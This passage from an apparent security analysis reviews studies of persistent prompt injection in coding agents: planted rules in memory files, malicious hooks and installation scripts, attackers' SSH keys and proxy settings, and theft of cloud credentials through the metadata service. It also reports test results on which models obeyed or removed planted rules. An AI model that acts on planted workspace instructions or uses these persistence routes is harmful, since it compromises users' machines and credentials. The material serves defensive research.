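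In 18 sessions, the model identified the file as an attack in its reasoning. Three of those sessions produced insecure code for a task that the same agent had completed securely without the file. In one of these three, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described the file as an adversarial instruction and decided to disregard it, but still wrote insecure code. Another two of the 18 sessions produced secure code for a task that the same agent had completed insecurely without the file.

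The agents attempted each task only once per condition, so the failures could be ordinary variation and don't show that the model secretly obeyed. Across all tasks, the planted files changed the share of secure code by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two versions was secure, and in 15 of those it was the version written without the file. The study gives little evidence that these files work as attacks, but it does show that a model's code still needs testing even when the model is suspicious.

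The study also found that milder wording drew less suspicion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called the forceful version an attack in a third of its sessions but never called the mild one an attack. Sonnet 5.5 called neither version an attack, although Claude Code records only a summary of the model's reasoning. Sonnet named the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the user, which would help a reviewer find the source of a missing check. The final message mentioned the file in only four of the 18 sessions in which a model suspected an attack.

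Recognising one attack may, however, protect a model against another. *Bad Memory* ran sequences with a different attack in the first and last sessions. Opus 4.7 installed the vulnerable package in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50% when that attack came before credential theft, but neither model ever installed it when credential theft came first. The researchers suggest that the blatant credential attack made the models more suspicious of the subtler package attack. Since each session starts with a fresh context, any such suspicion must have come from the files. Opus 4.7 had left the credential rule in place, so it probably saw both rules together, while GPT-5.5 had usually replaced the credential rule with its own security warning. An attacker who plants only subtle instructions would avoid leaving either of these cues in the files.

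### Refusing without removing

The third premise is that a refusal ends the compromise. To test this, *Bad Memory* ran sequences of three sessions, with the workspace files carried over from one to the next. The first and third sessions used tasks that could set off the same attack, and the second used an unrelated task. The researchers then checked whether the planted text was still in the files.

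| Model | Mean attack success over both tests | Sequences in which the planted text survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Opus 4.7 followed the planted rules less often than Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, but it left the text in place in 29 of 30 sequences. It refused to steal credentials every time but never removed the rule. With the credit card rule, it told the user that the text looked like a prompt injection, recommended deleting the lines and asked whether it should do so. It asked even though, under the workspace's rules, the agent was supposed to update these files without asking permission.

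Asking before deleting a suspicious rule is defensible, because an agent that deletes such rules freely may delete real ones, and an attacker could exploit that habit to remove security rules. But if nobody reads the question, the text stays in the file. A later session may then use a weaker model, for instance because the user is close to a usage limit. In the single-session tests, Haiku 4.5 followed the credential rule that Opus 4.7 refused in 80% of trials.

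The OpenAI models, by contrast, often deleted the credential rule and replaced it with one against exposing secrets. The planted text survived to the end of the sequence in none of GPT-5.2's ten trials and 20% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2 had obeyed the rule in three of its ten first sessions, but by this measure it still left safer workspaces than a model that always refused.

Removing the planted text works even when the model is weak. In *HarnessSafe*, attacks on Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 25.8% of 279 cases. When the researchers cleaned the stored content before the later task, the rate fell to 1.8%. The researchers knew exactly what to remove, but a real operator often won't.

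A successful attack can also leave malicious code in the project, in addition to the planted text. In the repeated test of credential theft, the attack's success rate against Haiku 4.5 rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the last. The researchers' explanation is that the model had already written the key-printing code into one program, and finding it there when writing the next made the model less likely to treat the rule as suspicious. If so, deleting the rule wouldn't be enough, because the model's earlier code would still serve as an example.

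This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Across all the experiments, Haiku 4.5 obeyed the credential rule in 28 of 40 first sessions (70%). At that rate, ten successes out of ten would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so something probably changed. But in four of the ten sequences, the first session didn't count as a success and the last one did. Earlier output can explain those four only if the model had written something similar that didn't meet the researchers' definition of success.

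A falling rate can also mislead. For the vulnerable package, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both dropped from 80% to 10% because the package was already on the machine and the models had no reason to install it again, not because they had become more cautious.

### How much ten trials can show

If an attack never works in ten trials, its true success rate could still be fairly high. The largest rate consistent with that result, at a one-sided 95% confidence level, is the rate *p* at which ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

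(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 26%

A single 0% in the first table therefore doesn't rule out a success rate of one in four. Opus 4.7's refusal to steal credentials has more support, because the model also refused in every session of the longer sequences, for a total of 70 sessions. If those sessions were independent and similar enough to combine, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 4%. The same model's 90% attack success rate for the vulnerable package was less stable, falling to between 70% and 80% when the researchers ran that attack in the first session of the longer sequences.

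The design also makes it difficult to compare the three goals. The researchers always planted each goal in its own file, so a difference between two columns could come from the goal, the file or both. Opus 4.7 may have refused credential theft because the request was blatant, or because it treats rules in the auto-loaded file differently from rules in a preferences file. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to plant every rule in every file.

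### Rules that the agent saved itself

In *Bad Memory*, the researchers wrote the attacker's rule into the file. *MemHarmBench*, by Wang and colleagues, also covers the earlier step, where the agent decides whether to save the rule.

The benchmark combines 24 attack templates with 12 settings, such as email, finance and code repositories, to make 288 cases. The attacks harm the user, the project's owner or an outsider. In one case, an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient of an expense payment. The agent may save this instruction as a rule. The researchers then remove the note and start a new session in which the user asks for a routine expense summary. The attack succeeds if the summary names the attacker's company, even though no money moves.

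In 192 of the cases, the rule arrives in outside content. Wang and colleagues ran each of these cases three times with every combination of harness and model. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Harness and model | Agent saved the rule | Agent followed a saved rule | Agent saved and followed the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
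| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

Switching the harness changed how often the agent followed a saved rule by 12.5 percentage points with GPT-5 and 17 with Gemini-2.5-Flash, while switching the model changed it by only one to three. Part of the difference between harnesses may come from the test itself, because the researchers carried over selected memory files for OpenClaw but a broader set of saved state for Claude Code. Neither model is recent, so these results are weak evidence of how the best current models would behave.

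In the other 96 cases, a collaborator with few privileges gave the rule as an instruction, and agents followed 75% to 90% of the rules they had saved. Those cases use different attacks than the document cases, so the higher rates don't prove that a collaborator's instruction is more persuasive than a document.

As in *Bad Memory*, attacks succeeded most often when the harmful part looked routine. Agents followed about 85% of saved rules that changed a protected setting in a maintenance plan, and about 85% of those that added an attacker's marker to a shared document. They followed 35% of rules that changed how many times to attempt an operation, which were meant to waste resources.

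Separate tests examined what makes an agent save a rule. The rule promoted one product in a ranking, and the agent saw it only once. When the product suited the user's request, agents running GPT-5 saved the rule in 60% of cases in OpenClaw and 50% in Claude Code. When the product didn't suit the request, they saved it in 30% and 25% of cases. When the rule instead told the agent to replace the ranking with an unrelated summary, agents saved it in 15% to 20% of cases and followed it in 5% or fewer.

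In another test, the planted note carried, as a warning sign, a label that didn't match the record the agent was working on. With either model, this reduced by 20 percentage points the share of rules that Claude Code saved. But once the agent had saved a rule despite the mismatch, it followed the rule almost as often as usual (62.5% compared with 75% for GPT-5, and 66.7% compared with 70% for Gemini-2.5-Flash).

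Claude Haiku 5.5, the most recent model in the study, saved a planted ranking rule after a single exposure in 60% of cases when the rule was text on a web page and in 52.5% when the same words were in an image. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so a larger model from the same generation might save the rule less often.

### Why studies disagree about writing to memory

*Bad Memory* reports that outside content rarely led an agent to overwrite its own trusted files. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents saved planted content in 77.4% of attempts on average. Other studies also report high rates:

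| Study | Harness and models | How the request reached the agent | Share saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Bad Memory* | Claude Code and Codex | Outside content, in preliminary trials | "Rarely", with no figure |
| Xie and colleagues | OpenClaw-like agent, five models | Given to the agent as a request | 37.0% to 98.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, main study | Claude Code and OpenClaw, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash | Outside content, with a task that asked the agent to adopt a convention and a second chance to save it | 75.0% to 91.7% |
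| Wang and colleagues, separate text tests | Same harnesses and models | Outside content, seen once | 15% to 60% |

How the request reaches the agent probably explains much of the difference. Xie and colleagues gave the adversarial request to the agent directly, and an agent should normally save what its user asks it to. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoRedClaw* that a user's request to edit a settings file hardly looks harmful, so they let their simulated attacker act only through outside content such as emails, web pages and files. The two sets of results from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation, with lower rates when the agent saw the rule only once, although the cases also differed.

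The results also depend on which models are tested. Xie and colleagues tested no Claude models, and a study using only models that save as rarely as GLM-5.1 would have reported much more resistance.

Where the instruction is written may also matter. *Bad Memory* looked at files of standing instructions, such as the auto-loaded file, which its researchers suspect agents treat as more privileged. Wang and colleagues looked at the memory that Claude Code and OpenClaw maintain for themselves, where saving new information is routine. The harness alone doesn't seem to stop agents from saving malicious instructions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) also tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, and agents wrote the attacker's rule to persistent memory in 61.7% to 77.5% of trials.

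The claim in *Bad Memory* is also the least well supported of these results. It rests on early attempts that the researchers mention in a footnote and among the study's limitations. They don't report how many attempts they made, only that such attacks "do not trivially succeed". But a determined attacker can do better. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used optimised emails to get a false memory saved, hidden from the user and later acted on in 71.4% of test cases with Sonnet 4.6, and in 87.5% with GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw.

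The findings are therefore compatible. Simple attempts to rewrite an agent's instruction files through outside content may usually fail, while requests that seem to come from the user, or that fit the task, often get into its memory. The coding agent in the running example reads a stranger's page once while looking up an error, which is closest to the single-exposure tests. A write rate between 15% and 60% is therefore a reasonable first guess for models like those tested. The rate would probably be towards the upper end if the page presented its rule as part of the fix for that error.

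## Workspace files that run code

A line planted in a coding agent's notes has no effect unless a model reads it and acts on it, but some other files in the workspace can run code without the model. For example, a settings file can name a command that the harness runs at the start of every session. An attacker who can change that file can run their own code when the next session starts, however well the model is trained to refuse.

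Several kinds of file work this way. Hooks like that session-start command can also run at other times, such as when the user sends a message. Editor tasks are commands that build or set up a project, and some run as soon as a developer opens the folder. Tool-server configuration lists outside programs that give the agent extra tools, along with the command that starts each one. These programs usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Permission settings contain no commands, but the harness uses them to decide which actions need a person's approval, so an attacker who changes one can remove a safeguard without manipulating the model.

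### Four groups of files

In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) sort the files that coding agents rely on into four groups. Both work at Google, which owns the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. The last column of the table adds whether an attack through each group needs the model's cooperation.

| Group | What the files do | Examples | Must the model cooperate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
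| What executes | Start commands during ordinary project work | Editor tasks, debugger and container setup | No |
| What instructs | Give the model standing guidance | Auto-loaded files, the text of a skill | Yes |
| What connects | Set permissions, hooks, tool servers and network addresses | Agent settings | Usually not |
| What extends | Add third-party code to an editor or browser | Extensions | No |

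VirusTotal had received real samples from every group. One, first uploaded on 19 March 2026, was an editor tasks file in a folder presented as a coding challenge. The file fetched code from a public text-sharing page and ran it in memory. No antivirus engine flagged it for several days, but an analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, later confirmed it was malicious. It resembled campaigns often attributed to North Korea, in which attackers send IT professionals fake technical tests.

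A sample from the "instructs" group directed an agent to send API keys and configuration files to an outside address under the pretext of maintenance, and not to tell the user. It had gone undetected for nearly two months.

In the "connects" group, two settings files redirected Claude Code's traffic from Anthropic to proxies run by unknown third parties, who can read the user's prompts and code and could alter the replies. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra treat these files as weaponised, but the evidence is weaker than for the tasks file. They found no formal malware detections for the public sites of the one service they investigated, and some users may knowingly install such settings to get cheaper access to a model.

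The samples are weak evidence of how common such files are, because the article promotes Google's scanner and uses them to show what it catches. But they show that scanners looking for known malicious code can miss a short, valid settings file.

### Skills and other hard cases

A skill is a folder that teaches an agent how to do a certain kind of task, and the agent loads it when a request seems to need it. Each skill has a file of written instructions and may also include scripts and reference material (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). The instructions belong with the files that instruct and the scripts with those that execute, so a skill can belong to both groups. However, the model usually starts a script by following the instructions, so the attack still needs the model's cooperation once.

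That one decision gives little protection if running the script looks like normal work. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents 406 attacks against OpenClaw and two related agents, NemoClaw and SeClaw. In 20 of them, the user asked the agent to run a skill's script, which did its advertised job but also collected credentials. On NemoClaw, this worked in 80% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 40% with GPT-5.4, although Opus 4.6 was much more resistant across the whole benchmark. The researchers attribute this to Opus 4.6 being better at following instructions, since the user had asked for the script to be run.

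Some skills also include a plugin, which the harness loads into its own process at startup without involving the model. Malicious plugins succeeded in every test on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, with all five models. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins from skills, so its users can't use legitimate ones either.

A script's access depends on where the agent runs. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, which has since added optional isolation. The skill format also doesn't require a binding list of the files and network addresses a skill needs, so neither a user nor a scanning tool can tell whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough. In July 2026, one campaign that exploited skills reached more than 1.7 million installations and harvested SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-registry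 tokens.

Hooks can also be hard to classify, because the harness runs a hook's command without input from the model but may then add the command's output to the context. The model can ignore that output, as Opus 4.7 ignored the credential rule in *Bad Memory*, but the command has already run by then.

### From a settings file to automatic execution

In the running example, suppose the coding agent installs a package it needs to run the library's tests, and the package contains an attacker's code. During installation, that code adds a hook to the harness's settings file. The tests pass, and the conversation history shows only a successful installation.

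When the harness starts the next morning, it reads its settings and runs the command in the session-start hook. This launches the attacker's program under the agent's account before the model receives any text. The program will run again at every later start. Removing the package or switching to a stronger model does not remove the hook.

This sequence can fail at fewer points than a stored prompt injection, because the model doesn't have to act on anything. The attacker's success depends almost entirely on whether the hook is written and whether anyone removes it before the next start.

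Here the attacker's own code wrote to the file. An attacker who could only give the model instructions would have to get the model to write to it, so a refusal could still prevent the attack. In both cases, the code runs automatically after the write.

### Attacks on coding agents in 2025

By 2025, researchers had shown that these routes worked in widely used products. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents by intercepting the messages between each agent and its model and by reverse-engineering the software. It considered attackers who could place files in the user's workspace and attackers who controlled only outside content, such as a web page.

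The team found 15 security issues and combined them into complete attacks. Five of the eight agents let attackers run arbitrary commands, and four of those five also let them steal data from anywhere on the machine. None of these attacks needed the user to approve or do anything.

All eight agents loaded standing instructions from workspace files, and seven did so without notifying the user. Two agents stored their memory outside the workspace, where an attacker confined to the workspace couldn't reach it. This is a simple design choice, but it wouldn't stop a program with the user's full privileges.

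*Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) focuses on configuration files. It argues that earlier attacks were easy to notice because the agent's interface showed each harmful action as it happened. It therefore splits the attack into an infection stage, in which the agent changes a file, and a persistence stage, in which the change takes effect during later work.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to install a tool server from a repository that the attacker has copied and altered. The installation guide leads the agent to add a second command beside the server's startup command. The user expects a configuration change and the server works, so they have no reason to open the configuration file again. The attacker's command then runs each time the agent starts the server.

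The researchers got agents to write such content in all nine combinations of agent and editor they tested, and reported arbitrary command execution in all of them except Cursor. The models refused openly malicious requests and sometimes left a suspicious command out of the file, but they accepted commands that seemed to fit the installation.

Liu and colleagues also gave vendors seven checks, including whether the user can see what the agent retrieved, whether the approval summary includes the actual change, and whether the agent's file access is limited to the project folder. Several products failed the second check because their summaries could mention an edit to a configuration file without showing what the agent would write.

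How much vendors changed in response is unclear. Lee and colleagues anonymised the eight agents because disclosure was still under way, so readers can't match their findings to later updates. Two major vendors had acknowledged the Cuckoo reports when the team submitted its paper, but that doesn't mean they had fixed the problems. The 2025 results may therefore not hold for current versions.

### The Cisco demonstration and Anthropic's fix

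In April 2026, Cisco published a demonstration attack on Claude Code whose outcome is better documented. A user asked Claude Code to set up a repository and approved its offer to install the packages the repository needed. One package included a script that the package manager runs automatically during installation. Legitimate packages commonly include such scripts, and attackers are known to use them.

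The script changed three things:

- It overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each into the system prompt, the instructions that carry the most authority with the model.
- It added a hook to the user's global settings. The hook ran before every prompt, in every project, and its output went into the model's context.
- It edited the startup file of the user's shell so that Claude Code's automatic memory came back on at each launch, even if the user had turned it off.

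Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a set phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. Cisco then planted false security advice and asked Claude Code where to store an API key. It recommended a source file that the developer would share with others, argued against the safer options and gave no warning.

In response, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50. This should make the model less likely to follow planted memories, since they no longer carry the same authority as the harness's own instructions. Cisco reports no change to hooks, the part of the attack that did not depend on the model following instructions. The fix also doesn't address the installation script or the shell's startup file.

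Anthropic told Cisco that it considers the user's account fully trusted, so scripts running under that account are allowed to change settings and memories. This is reasonable, because a program with the user's full privileges could often replace the harness itself, which no setting inside the harness would prevent. Anthropic also said that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. That is harder to accept when the agent proposes the installation and the user sees only a routine request for approval.

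### Whether a steered agent will change these files

In the Cisco attack, the attacker could run code as soon as the package was installed. An attacker who can only influence the model succeeds only if the model makes the change for them.

In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks by someone who controls a service that a coding agent has to use, such as another team's backend. When the agent calls the service, it gets an error message that presents harmful instructions as steps for fixing the problem. None of the ten attacks edited a hook or an agent's settings. The closest ones changed a file's permissions or added the attacker's SSH key to a list of keys allowed to log in, both on harmless stand-in files.

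The researchers ran 15 trials of each attack on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The default settings let the agents run commands without a person's approval. After the first round, they reworded the instructions in some of the failed attacks to be less explicit.

| Action | Codex, original wording | Codex, reworded | Claude Code, original wording | Claude Code, reworded |
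| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change file permissions | 0% | 46.7% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Add the attacker's SSH key | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Install the attacker's package | 93.3% | Not tested | 100% | Not tested |

By itself, a result of zero successes in 15 trials would be weak evidence of safety, since the true success rate could still be as high as about 18%. The reworded attacks show that the agents were reacting partly to how the request sounded. Agents might similarly refuse an explicit request to edit a hook but often comply when the change looks like a repair.

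The package result may matter more, because an agent that refuses to edit its own settings may still install a package, and an installation script can then make the edit, as in the Cisco demonstration. The packages in this experiment were local stand-ins, and adding one to the project's list of dependencies also counted as a success.

The timing of the request also made a large difference. In a separate test with a simpler research harness, Fu and colleagues placed the same text in a document, in a log file or in an error message that answered the agent's own action. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attacks succeeded 8.9% of the time from the document, 35.6% from the log file and 93.3% from the error message. With Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. For a poisoned web page that the coding agent reads while looking up an error, the success rate is probably somewhere between those for the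 document and the error message.

Niu and colleagues came closer to testing configuration changes directly. Of their 60 attacks on persistent state, 50 concerned memory. In the other 10, a skill changed the harness's configuration, for example to let it run commands without asking or to remove a login requirement. The table gives the success rates for all 60 together.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
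| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |

These totals don't settle the question about configuration. Opus 4.6's 10% on OpenClaw is six successful attacks, so at least four of the ten configuration attacks failed. The highest figure is 48 successes, all of which could have come from the 50 memory attacks.

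The totals show that the choice of model matters a lot for persistent state as a whole, unlike for plugins, where every model did equally badly on OpenClaw and NemoClaw. Extra defences don't help every model, since attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded three times as often on SeClaw as on OpenClaw, even though SeClaw has more defences. Several of these models now have successors, so the individual rates are probably out of date.

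### Why the operating system can't easily tell the difference

Every change to a file passes through the operating system, which can block or record it whether it came from the model or an attacker's program. But the agent also writes to many of these files in its normal work, using the same account an attacker would use.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the operating system can do about this. Here, "self-state" means the memory, instructions and configuration that affect an agent's later behaviour. The paper assumes the attacker already controls the agent's decisions, but the operating system and any monitoring software are still trustworthy.

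They express the difficulty formally. Let O be the information available to a defence, such as the account, the file, the type of operation and the size of the change. Let π_O(x) be the record that the defence receives for an operation x. For some attacker's operation a and some legitimate operation ℓ, the records are identical:

π_O(a) = π_O(ℓ)

A rule that uses only this record must treat both operations the same way, so if it blocks the attacker's note, it also blocks an ordinary note of the same size in the same file. Chen and colleagues don't claim that every attack matches a legitimate operation in this way. A defence could distinguish the two by using more information, such as the content of the change or the agent's current task.

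The researchers tried to protect a memory file on Linux against six kinds of tampering: overwriting it, adding to it, emptying it, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and restoring write permission before overwriting it.

| Protection | Operations blocked | Operations still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only file owned by the agent's account | Overwrite, add, empty | Replace, delete, restore permission and overwrite |
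| Read-only file owned by the administrator | Overwrite, add, empty, restore permission and overwrite | Replace, delete |
| Immutable flag, AppArmor or Landlock | All six | None |

The first two protections failed because replacing or deleting a file requires permission to change its folder, and the agent still had that permission. The immutable flag prevents any change to a file, while AppArmor and Landlock restrict what a program can do with particular files. All three blocked every attack, but they also rejected an update the operator had approved.

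The researchers also ran detectors on 55 attacks and 60 ordinary runs, using a lightweight agent modelled on OpenClaw. In 35 of the attacks, a model made the harmful change after reading planted content. The researchers carried out the other 20 directly under the agent's account. The agent legitimately changed its own state in 32 of the ordinary runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
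| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Matches with preset rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model for each type of work | Unusual size or timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Patterns learned from earlier attacks | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

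Among ordinary runs, AIDE flagged exactly the 32 in which the agent had changed its own state, so it was responding to any state change, whether or not it came from an attack. The decision tree raised far fewer false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught 27% of the full set.

The false alarms would be a serious burden. If attackers changed an agent's state in 10 of every 1,000 sessions, then at the measured rates AIDE would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 530 false alarms. The decision tree would catch about three and raise about 50 false alarms. These are rough estimates, because the 60 ordinary runs came from only 20 scenarios.

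**Investigation and recovery.** The operating system did better at tracing and undoing changes. In all 21 attacks that went through the model, the logs identified the changed file and the agent as its writer. The logs contained the same information for 21 matching harmless runs, so they can help an investigator but can't show which change was malicious.

In a further test, backups restored the agent's files after all eight kinds of attack, as long as the agent's account couldn't reach the backups. When it could, an attacker was able to destroy them first. Restoring a backup also discards legitimate changes made after it, and someone still has to decide which backup predates the attack.

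### Making configuration read-only

This difficulty arguably applies mainly to memory. An agent has to save notes all the time but seldom needs to change its hooks or permissions, so the operator could lock the configuration and leave the memory writable.

For the harness's own settings, this reply is largely right. A lock that rejects legitimate updates causes little trouble if such updates are rare. Chen and colleagues found that sessions changed an average of 0.15 to 2.09 state files, depending on the type of work, and they note that changes to some of this state may need an operator's approval. Restricting what the settings can do also helps. Six of the ten configuration attacks by Niu and colleagues were impossible on SeClaw because it lacked the options they changed. None of the three agents had a lock on its configuration.

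Chen and colleagues tested prevention only on a memory file, so they didn't directly measure how well a lock on a configuration file works. But the Linux controls they used don't depend on what a file contains, so the same gaps should appear. An attacker could still delete or replace a configuration file marked as read-only. An effective lock also has to prevent deletion and replacement, and it has to be controlled by an account that the agent can't use.

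The company in the running example can do this fairly easily, because its agent has its own machine and can have its own account. It is harder on a developer's laptop, where the agent usually runs under the account that owns the settings. A malicious program running under that account has the same rights as the developer who would unlock the settings.

The lock must also cover every file that can start a program. The Cisco script used both the shell's startup file and the harness's settings, and attackers can also use editor tasks and tool-server configuration. If the operator misses one of these files, the attacker can use it to run code again at the next start.

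Users also ask agents to make these changes. Liu and colleagues surveyed 124 users of AI coding tools and found that 80% had asked an agent to set up a development environment from a project's instructions or were highly willing to. The figure was 74% for editing build files and 73% for updating editor settings. With a lock, a person would have to make or approve such changes.

Chen and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a trusted program that runs under a separate account and decides whether to write each change the agent proposes. An attacker with code-level control could still request a change but couldn't write to the file directly. If a person makes the decision, the program should show the exact change, because the Cuckoo attack relied on summaries that left it out.

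Telling the model not to make such changes is a weaker substitute. Fu and colleagues gave agents a policy against sensitive actions, including changes to permissions. Attack success fell to 6.0% with Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% with GPT-5.4-mini, but the agents completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests. The policy also has no effect on a program already running.

Making build files read-only would stop a coding agent from doing its job, because an agent that maintains a library has to edit the files that list the library's dependencies and define how to build and test it. Those files can run commands, so the operator has to either review changes before anything runs them or run the build somewhere that an attacker's code can do little harm.

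## How cloud metadata services hand out credentials

An attacker who can't change the coding agent's settings may still be able to steal the credentials for its machine's role, because the metadata service responds to the attacker's program as it would to any other.

### Why the service exists

A program that uses a cloud service has to prove its identity. The simplest way is to create a long-lived key and copy it to every machine that needs it. Anyone who finds the key in source code or an old backup can use it until somebody revokes it. Such keys are still common. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a study of thousands of organisations by a company that sells cloud monitoring, found that 30% of AWS user accounts had access keys more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023.

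The metadata service removes the need for these keys on the virtual machines that AWS calls EC2 instances. As AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains, the service supplies temporary credentials that change frequently, so nobody has to write a key into a program or deliver one to the machine. The exchange has four steps:

1. The operator attaches a role to the machine.
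2. A program on the machine sends a web request to the service's link-local address, which only software on that machine can reach.
3. The service returns temporary credentials for the role, and the program uses them to sign its requests to storage and other cloud services.
4. The credentials expire, and the program asks for new ones.

The metadata service accepts a request as proof of identity and requires no password, because normally only software on the machine can reach its address. Some arrangement like this is hard to avoid, since a password would be another secret that somebody had to put on the machine first.

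However, this proof identifies the machine, not the program making the request. Datadog Security Labs' *Stealing EC2 instance credentials through the Instance Metadata Service* notes that any application on the machine can reach the service, and that an attacker can use the credentials from elsewhere. Stolen credentials expire, but an attacker whose code is still on the machine can request new ones.

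Operators can limit where stolen credentials work by setting up a data perimeter, a set of rules that accept credentials only from trusted accounts or networks. Datadog found that 55% of organisations on AWS had one in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. Most of these rules covered individual resources, such as one storage bucket, rather than the whole organisation.

### Capital One and the second version

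In the original version of the metadata service, now called IMDSv1, one ordinary web request returns the credentials. This makes it a good target for server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request they chose from inside its network. The attacker can do this without running code on the machine if a program there will fetch an address they supply and return the result.

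In 2019, an attacker stole credentials from the US bank Capital One through the metadata service. A misconfigured web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, passed the attacker's requests on to the service. The attacker obtained the credentials of the firewall's role and used them to copy personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

AWS released a second version, IMDSv2, later that year. The announcement doesn't mention Capital One, but the first weakness it covers is a misconfigured web application firewall. IMDSv2 adds three checks:

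- **A token.** A program must first send a PUT request, a type that websites and browsers seldom use. The service replies with a secret token, which the program has to include in a header of every later request. The token lasts for up to six hours and works only on the machine that requested it.
- **A check for proxies.** The service refuses to issue a token if the request carries the header that proxies usually add to show where a request originally came from.
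- **A hop limit.** Every packet on a network carries a counter. Each device that forwards the packet subtracts one, and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. AWS sets the counter to 1 by default on the reply that contains the token, so a machine misconfigured as a router can't pass the token on to an outsider.

The token stops many SSRF attacks because the attacker often controls only the address, and can't change the request type or add a header.

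Google Cloud and Azure use a simpler check that requires a fixed header on each request. AWS argues that this works only when the attacker can't set headers, and that many of the SSRF flaws it analysed let attackers set them. AWS has an interest in the comparison, but its argument is sound. An attacker who can get through IMDSv2 must be able to set a header, so they could also pass the simpler check, but an attacker who can pass the simpler check can't necessarily get through IMDSv2.

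The simpler check may still have protected more machines. An earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* noted that Azure and Google Cloud enforced their protections by default, while AWS customers historically had to enforce IMDSv2 on each machine. Datadog Security Labs estimated that as many as 93% of EC2 instances did not enforce it in September 2022, and later reported that 21% did in 2023 and 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) found that half of instances enforced IMDSv2 and that older ones were less likely to.

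Requiring IMDSv2 matters more than using it, because an attacker can choose IMDSv1 on any machine that accepts both versions, even if the machine's own software always uses IMDSv2. Operators hesitate to require IMDSv2 partly because, as AWS warns, applications that rely on IMDSv1 may stop working properly. AWS counts the IMDSv1 requests on each machine, so an operator can wait until there are none before turning it off. AWS also marks credentials with the version that issued them, so a storage bucket can reject any that came from IMDSv1.

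### Does IMDSv2 protect an agent?

IMDSv2 protects an agent only if the attacker can't complete the token exchange. It is fair to assume this for many websites with an SSRF flaw, but for an agent it depends on the agent's tools. The table covers machines that accept only IMDSv2.

| What the attacker can use | Does IMDSv2 prevent the theft? |
| --- | --- |
| A fetch tool where the model chooses only the address | Yes |
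| A web request tool where the model also chooses the request type and headers | No |
| A shell, or a program running directly on the machine | No |
| A program in a container on Docker's default network, hop limit of 1 | Yes, while the program stays in the container |
| The same container, hop limit of 2 | No |

If an agent can only fetch URLs, prompt injection gives an attacker something very similar to SSRF, because the fetch tool sends its requests from inside the network. With IMDSv1, the credentials would enter the model's context, and the attacker could try to make the agent leak them through its next request. With IMDSv2, the tool never gets the token because it can only open URLs.

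A more flexible tool removes this protection. Developers often give agents a general web request tool because many online services need particular headers. If the model can choose the request type, set headers and read the reply, it can complete the IMDSv2 exchange. The attacker still has only instruction-level control, so the model may refuse, but it is safer for the tool itself to reject all requests to internal addresses. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* recommends checking whether an agent's network tools can reach services on its own machine.

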